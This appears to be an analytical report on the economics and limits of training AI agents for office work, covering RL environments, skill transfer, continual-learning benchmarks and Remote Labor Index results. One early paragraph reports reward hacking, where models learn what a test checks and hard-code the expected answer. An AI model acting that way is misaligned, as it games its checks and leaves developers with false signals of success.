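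Next, the model attempts each task many times, varying its steps, and the training program compares the attempts. In GRPO, a common algorithm, each attempt gets an advantage A = (r − m) ÷ s, where r is its score, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores for all attempts at that task. The program adjusts the model's weights to make steps from attempts with a positive A more probable and steps from attempts with a negative A less probable. If two of eight attempts pass (score 1) and six fail (score 0), each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

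If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of producing at least one success. As the model improves, it starts to pass some harder tasks, and developers can drop the easy ones once it passes them about 70% of the time.

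The grader is the weak point in this kind of training. Douglas told Patel in May 2025 that models sometimes find out what a software test checks and write the expected answer into the program. Interviewees called this reward hacking and ranked resistance to it above every other quality. An expense grader that checked only whether payments stayed within the policy limits might teach a model to cut every large claim to the limit, whatever the receipts showed.

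### What it would cost to teach an occupation

In a hypothetical example, an occupation of one million people paid $60,000 each costs employers $60 billion a year. If 500 environments at $1 million each were enough to teach a model the work, they would cost $500 million, or 0.8% of one year's wages. Even if the model took over only a tenth of the work, it would save $6 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the environments in a month, leaving aside the cost of running the model.

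Now suppose the skills are used at only one firm, which has 1,000 such workers. Their wages total $60 million a year, so the same outlay would cover more than eight years of pay.

Most jobs mix general and local skills. Suppose the million workers are split evenly among 1,000 firms, and each firm needs its own version of a fraction f of the environments but can share the rest. The total cost is then $500 million × [(1 − f) + 1,000f].

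| Share of environments each firm needs for itself | Total cost | Share of one year's wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $5.5 billion | 9% |
| 10% | $50 billion | 84% |
| All | $500 billion | 833% |

If just one environment in a hundred has to be rebuilt for each firm, the total cost rises elevenfold. The wage argument therefore depends on how much practice on one employer's systems improves performance on another's. Some of the cost also recurs, because an environment built around a firm's expense policy needs updating when that policy changes.

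### What developers pay now

Barber and Denain found prices that make the $1 million figure reasonable for a large environment. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each and rarely as much as $20,000. A $300,000 copy plus 350 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $1 million.

Developers also pay for the computing power used to train on each task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize of about $2,400 per task. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. On either estimate, the compute wasted on a badly made task can cost more than the task itself.

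At these prices, teaching a model local skills could be affordable for a large employer. If a firm needed five $300,000 copies and 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each, plus compute at Mechanize's rate, the total would be $23.5 million, or about five months of wages for 1,000 workers. For a firm with 20 such workers, it would be almost 20 years of wages. The 5,000 figure is the weak point of this estimate, because the number of tasks needed depends on how much the model already knows.

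Spending on training environments is growing quickly from a small base. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $500 million per occupation, $1 billion would cover two occupations. Redwood Research calculated that it would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each or ten million at $100. Developers could afford far more, since OpenAI is forecast to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

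Management and quality control may be tighter limits than money. Interviewees said experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher at one AI company said that many of the copied websites on offer were too buggy to be useful. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, notes that environments for computer use also take a lot of rote software engineering. Barber and Denain expected office software, such as spreadsheets and customer databases, to be a main area of growth, so developers were already moving towards the tasks that Bricken and Douglas had in mind.

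### How far practice transfers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers do not need a reinforcement-learning environment for every skill. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning today to the early days of pre-training. GPT-1, trained largely on fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, could do tasks it had not been trained on, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right proportion. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in a similar way as developers extend it from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other kinds of work. He said that models already transfer a good deal from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements.

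Other people in the business were less sure. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to make but did not transfer as well to other abilities. Douglas himself implied limited transfer in May 2025. When Patel asked whether a model could reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, Douglas said it depended on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train it on interpreting the tax code.

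Li and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when their tools changed, whereas training designed with the harness in mind improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In the other, a system called Polar trained the same model inside different harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which was made by the model's own developer, and 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex. Perhaps the model had already learned to work in Qwen Code but still had to learn the conventions of Codex. If so, an employer with unusual software could gain a lot from its own training, but it would have to pay for that training because general training had not covered its software.

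Neither experiment measured transfer between employers. A direct test would train a model in simulations of the finance departments at, say, 50 firms, then compare its performance at ten other firms before and after training. If the gain at the ten were nearly as large as the gain at the 50, the cost would lie near the top of the table above. If most of the gain disappeared at the ten, each employer would have to pay for its own training.

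### Work that is hard to score or slow to finish

Work whose results a computer can't check is as much a problem for training as for retries. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees noted that even in programming, many solutions pass the tests, but some are much better engineered than others.

One reply is to grade with a marking scheme. Douglas pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which doctors wrote medical questions and criteria for a good answer, and models could apply the criteria. His rule of thumb was that a model can probably grade anything an ordinary person could grade with the same instructions. He thought the problem was harder where grading needs expertise or taste. Supervised fine-tuning needs only good examples, not a grader, but a model trained this way mostly learns to imitate the people in the examples. Amodei, who is otherwise very confident, said his one fundamental doubt,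 even over long periods, was about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Long tasks add another problem, slow feedback. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel points out that an agent might need to work on a computer for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job correctly. Processing images and video from the screen also increases the compute needed for each attempt.

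A pass-or-fail score also carries very little information. On average, it carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where p is the chance of passing and one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the model passes 2% of the time, each score carries about 0.14 bits on average, even if the attempt takes thousands of steps.

Bricken replied that tasks could be broken into parts. People practise the hard parts of a job separately, and he thought models could do the same once they were good enough at the basics. For example, an environment can start an expense agent at the point where a receipt does not match a claim, skipping the hour of routine work before it. Douglas thought some longer tasks were easier to judge, because a distant result such as whether a business makes money needs no marking scheme.

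These two replies are hard to combine. Splitting a long job into parts requires a score for every part, and those scores are often missing. Judging only the final result avoids that problem but makes feedback late and sparse again. Some results also can't be sped up. Douglas gave the example of biology, where progress depends on how fast cells grow. An insurer may likewise wait years to learn whether it priced a policy well, though a simulation could use old policies with known outcomes.

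### Scarce recordings and machine-made practice

Language models learned to write from the enormous amount of text already on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of data on people using office software. Patel quotes Mechanize, which compares the problem to trying to train GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough computing power.

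Douglas saw no fundamental difference between using a computer and writing programs. He said that models could already interpret screenshots and locate objects in them, and that computer use was only somewhat harder to turn into tasks with clear feedback. He thought AI companies had put programming first because it was valuable and easier to train, and because researchers respected a model that could beat them at mathematics more than one that could beat them at Excel. If he is right, computer use lags because companies gave it lower priority, and they could change that even if methods stopped improving.

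Models could also build their own practice tasks. Patel considered whether models good at writing websites could generate millions of toy applications to practise on. He suspected this would take longer than it sounds, since OpenAI took about two years after GPT-4 to release o1, its first model trained to reason on problems with checkable answers.

Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that AI could help people build training environments well before it could build good ones mostly by itself. It guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new kind of high-quality environment, and that a model could do this mostly by itself only if it succeeded at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. It expected models to reach that level in about three years if progress stayed on trend. Progress would probably be slower if methods were frozen, though a freeze in late 2026 would start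 from much stronger models than those of 2025.

Access to software is another difficulty. Some companies help AI developers build environments or connect agents to their products, but Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain.

### The rising price of each gain

Even with enough good tasks, training may become too expensive to continue. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the best-known version of this argument. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two ways of raising scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, using charts OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. Letting a model do 100 times as much reasoning when it answers raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000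 times as much reinforcement learning.

Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Each new generation used about 100 times more computing power for pre-training than the last. Earlier research suggested that about 1,000 times more reasoning at the time of use would give a similar gain. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, so the same gain would take about 1,000,000 times more of it.

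Developers could ignore this at first because they used so little computing power for reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two use equal amounts, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large, since 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 10. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached this point. In October 2025, Ord thought one more tenfold increase might still be affordable for the other leading companies, but he saw no cheap gains after that.

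Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. It also argues that training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. In one published comparison, at a far smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer algorithm as with GRPO. Epoch AI attributes much of the recent progress to better and more varied tasks. In a frozen-methods stall, developers could keep improving the tasks but not invent better algorithms, so only part of this reply would still hold.

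Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees steady gains from reinforcement learning across a wide variety of tasks, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training. This is compatible with Ord's view, because each equal gain then takes several times more training than the last. Amodei and Ord mainly disagree about how steeply scores rise and how much more improvement companies need.

Ord's argument applies less directly to new skills. His numbers are for a subject on which OpenAI had already trained its models heavily, and Epoch AI notes that companies have since put much of their effort into new areas. Douglas said that language models improve quickly at the start of training on a task because they already have much of the knowledge it requires. A company might therefore train models to do many kinds of office work acceptably at fairly low cost, then find it very expensive to make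 them nearly perfect at any one kind. Near-perfect performance may be what matters most to an employer who wants to replace a worker.

### Is building skills by hand a bad sign?

In an essay reposted by Grilo (2026) in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel sees the market for environments as evidence that today's models lack something important. If models will soon learn on the job, he says, there is little point in building skills into them beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software before they can work. He gives the example of today's robots, which people can control remotely to do useful work after a little practice. The hardware is therefore good enough, yet developers still collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

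Patel's best-known example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to do. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own. Suppose sorting the dots takes up 5% of a $60,000 job, or $3,000 a year. Fifty practice tasks at the lowest price Barber and Denain report would cost $10,000 before computing costs, which is more than three years of that part of the salary.

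Patel considers the reply that it is more efficient to teach a skill once and copy it to every user. He accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. He concludes that developers can't automate even a single job by teaching a fixed set of skills, because each worker's tasks change from day to day.

His argument does more to weaken the claim that human-level AI is near than the claim that training could automate much office work, because Bricken's forecast already assumed that models would be taught task by task. A missing ability prevents automation only where the substitute for it costs more than the wages it saves. That could easily be true of a biologist with dozens of small local tasks, but it would less often be true of a claims clerk whose work resembles that of thousands of others. AI companies also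 have a reason to teach models Excel now, even if they expect to have models that learn better later, because customers will pay for the skill in the meantime.

Patel's argument is stronger for whole jobs. Even if developers taught a model all the tasks that many employers share, each employer would still need someone to do its local work. Much of an occupation's work could then be automated while most of its jobs remained, at least where firms couldn't easily combine the remaining work into fewer jobs.

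### The forecast for computer-use agents

In the May 2025 interview, Patel pressed both guests for dates, which gives us a way to test how fast this kind of training works. Their answers about agents that operate ordinary software were more specific than their five-year forecast for office work.

| Task | Date | Answer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply three edits in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | "Totally" (Douglas) |
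| Book a flight | May 2026 | "Totally" (Douglas) |
| Reliably fill in receipts for company expense reports | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" (Douglas) |
| Point out the items it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Yes, though somewhat tricky (Douglas) |
| Reliably do a person's whole tax return | End of 2026 | Only if someone at an AI company cared about it (Douglas) |

The following month, Patel summarised this as a forecast that an agent would do his taxes from start to finish by the end of 2026, including emailing people for missing invoices. That was a stronger claim than Douglas had made. Patel himself guessed there was a 50% chance that by 2028 an agent would do this for his small business as well as a competent manager could in a week.

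Li and colleagues' tests of October 2026 are a partial check. They ran ALE-CLI, 99 professional tasks in areas such as finance, life sciences and computing, and gave every agent 14 tools for operating a computer. Most tasks had a two-hour limit, and agents could earn partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 58%. Claude Opus 5 reached 54% in its best harness, and the best scores of the other three models were between 51% and 55%.

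These agents averaged 58% with partial credit, so many tasks ended incomplete or wrong. They were not reliable enough to leave alone with professional work of this kind. But ALE-CLI doesn't test expense receipts or flight bookings, and agents could do some of the work through the command line instead of a screen, so the scores can't show whether Douglas's narrower forecasts were right. His forecast about a whole tax return came with a condition that makes it hard to say whether he was wrong.

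Programming went much better. In the same interview, Douglas expected agents to do close to a day of a junior engineer's work by about May 2026. By autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5 was solving nearly every task on SWE-Bench Pro V2, although such tests cover only part of an engineer's job. Programming had the clearest scores and, along with mathematics, the most training environments, which fits Douglas's view that models master whatever developers can give them practice on.

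The five models also scored much closer together on ALE-CLI than on Terminal-Bench 4. Partial credit may explain some of this. The narrower spread could also mean that skill on hard command-line tasks carries over only weakly to other professional work, in which case developers would have to train models for that work directly.

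## Can a system that does not learn on the job replace an employee?

Training can teach a model the work that many employers share, but each employer also has its own ways of doing things, which new staff learn on the job. AI researchers use the term continual learning for lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, and the models that companies deploy today lack it. In June 2025 Patel made this lack his main objection to Bricken and Douglas's forecast, and he based his estimate that a stall would remove under 25% of white-collar employment on it.

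### Patel's argument

Patel doubted that large companies were slow to use AI because their managers were stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to rewrite his podcast's automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him draft essays. Models ought to be at their best on short, self-contained language tasks like these, but he rated them five out of ten. It bothered him more that they did not get better. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what excited him and his audience, whereas all he could do with a model was keep changing the prompt.

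In his view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compared working without this kind of learning to a saxophone lesson in which a student makes one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

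He did notice models improving within a session. When he co-wrote an essay, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions could be good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. The improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summaries didn't preserve it well either. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shortens a long session to a summary and continues from there. It would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

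So he still paid a person to rewrite his transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could do it. Likewise, he expected AI to do many office subtasks fairly well but few whole office jobs. He thought more training data would change little without progress in continual learning, so his 25% applies to frozen methods as well as frozen models. He gave no calculation for that figure.

### Facts, skills and preferences

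Patel's examples do not distinguish between the different things an employee gains on the job. A video editor, for example, learns facts, such as where the footage is and which guest asked for a passage to be cut. Her skill improves, so she edits faster and makes fewer mistakes. She also learns her employer's preferences, including some he has never put into words.

Software can store facts easily. Suppose a job has 200 local rules that each take 100 words to explain. That is 20,000 words, or roughly 27,000 tokens. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens at once, or about 25 novels. The rules would fill about a third of one. A firm would write them down once, every copy of the model could read them before every task, and the firm would still have them when an employee left.

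The saxophone analogy is a poor guide to these rules, because playing is a physical skill that is very hard to put into words. The student in the analogy has also never played before, while a language model has had years' worth of general practice in training. A closer comparison might be an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and reads notes on its repertoire. She would still miss things the other players know from years together, but she would not need to learn the instrument from the notes.

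Preferences are harder to write down than rules, but people can often show them by example, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. If a few corrected paragraphs were enough to teach the model Patel's style during a session, he argues, Patel could collect such corrections and load them at the start of every session. For the lost programming improvement, Mowshowitz suggests explaining the reason in a code comment, so that the agent sees it whenever it considers a change. He hadn't tested this idea.

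Mowshowitz also disputes the saxophone analogy, because the next student could read millions of words, use tools, and restart from the same mental state as often as the teacher liked. He was confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play essentially perfectly. This would store the skill in software instead of in the model. Many office skills could be stored this way too. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes in a monthly reconciliation, for example, can write a script that does it the same way every time. Scripts are much less useful for skills that consist of judgement, such as choosing the most interesting minute of an interview.

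### Do agents with memory get better at repeated work?

If models were frozen, engineers would have three main substitutes for learning. They could keep the full history of past work in the model's input, save notes or skill files (stored instructions for a type of task), or use retrieval, where software searches past material and adds the relevant parts to the input. Several groups tested these methods in 2026.

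Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system through a series of related tasks twice, once with its experience retained and once with a fresh start every time. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. In one series, the agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and it earned more by using fewer searches. Halfway through, a change to the database made some of its earlier knowledge wrong.

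| Memory method | Model (2026) | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notes that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
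| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Experience helped every system in the table, but the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and dedicated memory software did no better than keeping the full history. Results also varied widely by kind of work. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database questions. The top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, learned almost nothing that helped it with a codebase, poker or a set of medical studies. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep an early wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it, which would be a serious fault in an employee.

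*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks in each of five fields, with feedback after each task. Agents that worked through the tasks in sequence scored higher than agents that started afresh on each one in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 0.38 to 0.61 in healthcare and from 0.59 to 0.63 in law, but gained only 0.005 in office work, where it scored about 0.72. The healthcare gain may partly reflect learning the expected form of an answer, since the model's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86 on questions that required an exact match but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended ones.

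Guan and colleagues also compared agents that wrote and revised skill files with agents that kept their past tasks and feedback in context. Across two models and three fields, both approaches averaged 0.57. Skill files helped more with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while keeping the full history was often better for open-ended work.

Badly managed notes can make an agent perform worse. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one session of an agent wrote skill files and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those files, much like Patel's line of saxophone students. Across three agent setups, the files lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no files. Curated skill files raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points, so the agents could use good instructions but did not write good ones themselves. *SoK* (2026) reports an earlier result from the same benchmark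 in which self-written files lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points. However, *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that model-written skills often beat handcrafted ones. In that test, each model answered once, without tools.

Better methods for choosing and revising notes seem to help. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, kept only skills that passed execution tests and showed the agent only those for the kind of task at hand. Over 12 rounds of code repair, averaged across 27 random orderings, this agent scored 0.055 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than one that never updated its memory. It scored 0.063 higher than an agent with a single shared memory, so shared memory was slightly worse than no learning. With *Skill∞* (2026), an automatic method for improving skill files, an agent solved 30.5% of the tasks it had failed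 both alone and with human-written skills, compared with 22.1% for an earlier method.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to an actual job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, covering 89 roles. In one sequence, a chip engineer compares the company's old processor design with a newer version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares them for security approval and writes a notice to customers. Each assignment draws on the findings of earlier ones. The agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, before it can start the next assignment.

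The best system was Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. With one revision allowed after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 28 of the 120 sequences. It passed the first assignment in 103 sequences. At each later stage it passed between 66% and 85% of the remaining sequences, with no steady decline, although the later checklists were longer. Experience may have helped, or only the easier sequences may have been left. The study did not include runs of the same agents with their memory erased between tasks, so the scores measure how well agents do connected work but not how much they learned from it.

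These tests consist of tens or hundreds of tasks, and none measures an agent's work for one employer over months. Patel had that comparison in mind when he imagined hiring an AI video editor and judging it after six months.

### Fine-tuning on a firm's own work

If AI methods stopped improving but models could still be trained, firms could also update a model's weights at regular intervals, using records of their own work. However, training on new material can overwrite what the model knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer describes two common workarounds. Developers can mix old material with the new, or they can leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. It describes adapters as suited to small changes but unwieldy for large ones, like using sticky notes to turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

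Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended fine-tuning in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He said models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he regarded both as differences of degree. An editor may change her habits after one remark, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs many scored attempts.

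Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product. The idea is plausible because Patel's business already produces the data. Each automatic draft, paired with the transcript his editor finishes, is an example of the work done to his taste. But Greenblatt also doubted that massive white-collar automation would happen without further AI progress. He thought something other than learning limited agents on most useful tasks in 2025, since they couldn't match what a human software engineer did in three hours and were often simply confused.

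In a comment on the same essay, Daniel Kokotajlo described the transition imagined in *AI 2027*, where developers fine-tune the model on fresh data every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He gave a 50% chance of proper learning on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up algorithmic research. A stall would rule out that speedup, but developers could still fine-tune the model every week.

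Cost would limit who could use a model with their own updated weights. In August 2026 Patel estimated that a server runs a model like DeepSeek V3 efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. A large company with its own version of the weights could generate that much traffic, but an individual might use over 100 times as much computing power per request as the company would. Patel noted that this applies when a firm needs a full set of updated weights, and adapters could avoid much of the problem.

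None of the 2026 benchmarks above updated any model's weights, so they provide little evidence about this substitute. Mowshowitz suggests that firms had not invested in it because a better general model would soon replace anything they customised, so a stall would encourage this investment as well as work on harnesses. He points out that employers already wait years for some recruits to become profitable, and they might accept a similar delay for an AI system they expected to keep. But his claim that a system could eventually do whatever human learning does assumes a new technique as important as the one behind reasoning models, which nobody would find if methods were frozen.

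### Has the objection weakened since 2025?

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel again argued that AI cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if it has to pass written notes from session to session. This time he imagined an endless line of students outside the music hall, and he still thought none of them would play well on the first try. He did not repeat or revise the 25% figure. His timeline has changed little. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and that December he expected this ability to arrive five to ten years after a first, partial version.

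The 2026 results weaken his claim that users are limited to the ability a model has at the start. With the same weights, a model often did better, and sometimes much better, when it could see its past work. But the results support his complaint that the improvement is brittle, because notes a model wrote for itself could make its results worse, and agents stuck with early mistakes. Models have also become much better at programming since Greenblatt wrote, so general confusion may now hold agents back less. If so, failure to learn could account for a larger share of the remaining problems.

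Continual learning may still be solved if AI research does not stall. Transformer reports that Douglas expected it to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but Patel was still writing about it as a future development that August. One proposed method, Google's Nested Learning, updates some parts of a model quickly and others slowly. Its test models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made models forget a little less. Like other proposals of this kind, it changes how models are built and trained, so it would not be available if methods were frozen.

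### Which jobs depend most on learning in post

A rough test is how well a competent temp or freelancer could do the job on the first day with a good written brief. Such a worker could do well at transcription, data entry, routine translation, standard customer enquiries and claims decided under written rules. They would do badly as an executive assistant, an account manager or the engineer who looks after an old in-house system, since much of the value in those jobs comes from knowing particular people, past decisions and unwritten exceptions.

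Long training alone doesn't protect a job from automation. American doctors train for many years, but most of what they learn is common to all hospitals, and developers could teach it once to a model that every hospital uses. Knowledge protects a job when it is specific to one employer or client and hard to write down.

The 25% estimate depends heavily on how much office work is of this kind. Mowshowitz thinks Patel generalised from unusual work, because his podcast is far more bespoke than most white-collar work. That seems likely, but neither of them measured it. Patel's estimate also assumes the firm has to keep each person who learns, although firms can sometimes pool the work that AI leaves among fewer people. Pooling is harder when that work depends on knowing the client. Suppose six account managers each spend a third of their time on such work. Two of them could do all of it, but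 they would first have to get to know the other four's clients. If those clients would leave rather than start again with a stranger, the firm would have reason to keep all six.

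## How much paid work can today's systems complete unaided?

Freelance work depends less than most work on learning on the job, because a client gives a stranger a brief and some files and the stranger sends back the finished work. It is therefore a sensible place to measure what today's systems could do if nobody improved them. The best-known test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By 10 November 2026, the best reported rate was 41.3%.

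### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built the index with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' ranking page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable, and its hours and cost. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but a few large projects raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

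In one project, the client supplies a voice-over for a tree-care company and wants an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds to match. In another, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring remade with a different cut of stone, plus photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Other projects involve floor plans, sound effects, data analysis and web applications.

The agent gets the brief and the files, then works without human help. Three trained reviewers compare each deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

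Scale Labs reports that its reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. That figure appears to date from the launch, when agents failed almost every project, which made agreement easy. Two reviewers who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time, mostly by failing the same ones. Judging is probably harder now that many more deliverables come close to the standard, so the recent rates may contain more judging error than the early ones.

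The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They exclude physical work, work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. Someone had also already found out what the client wanted and written it down. All of this favours AI. But the sample may be harder than typical office work in one way, because much of it is design, video, architecture and 3D modelling, where the agent has to produce something that looks right. A clerk who processes claims does very little of that. The automation rate for office work as a whole could therefore be higher or lower than the 41% on these projects.

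### A year of results

The published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which the table shows.

| System | Reported | Harness | Spending limit per project | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | Its own | $30 | 6 (2.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | Claude Cowork | Not stated | 10 (4.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Codex CLI with a critic | $50 | 15 (6.3%) |
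| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Claude Code with a critic | $50 | 20 (8.3%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Claude Code with a critic | $150 | 38 (15.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 43 (17.9%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 99 (41.3%) |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Press reports that month often gave Fable 5 a slightly higher rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1%, based on the 35 projects that had passed out of the 218 reviewed by then. The full count is 38 out of 240. The two November rates come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that reproduced the top of the ranking as of 10 November.

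In July the Center for AI Safety changed the models and the harness at the same time. Agents in the launch tests used either a command line or a simulated screen and mouse. The July agents had both, on a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. They could work for up to 24 hours and use a graphics processor when a project needed one. A critic agent also sent each deliverable back for revision until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center found that the critic improved results but published no scores without it, so the July rates cannot show how much of the improvement since launch came from the models.

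Fable 5 passed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8 in the same harness. Its spending limit was three times as high, mainly because its tokens cost more, so most of that gain probably came from the model. Opus 4.6 passed 10 projects in the older harness and Opus 4.8 passed 20 in the new one. If Opus 4.8 is at least as good a model as Opus 4.6, the new harness accounts for at most about ten projects, or four percentage points, allowing for chance. That limit may not apply to stronger models, because a critic can only help when the worker sometimes produces something acceptable, and Opus 4.6 rarely did.

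The ways projects failed at the launch also suggest what engineers could fix without a better model. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of failed projects had work of poor or "child-like" quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A project could fail in more than one way. A harness can easily catch an empty file or a video that stops too early, but it can do much less about a model that draws badly.

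### What a freeze in September would have cost

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report in *Agents on Rails* that Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and they tested it on programming tasks the next day. Ten weeks later, Fable 5.2 was at the top of the ranking. If every company had frozen its models on the day Fable 5.1 came out, engineers would have started with a system that passed 43 freelance projects, compared with 99 if the freeze had come ten weeks later.

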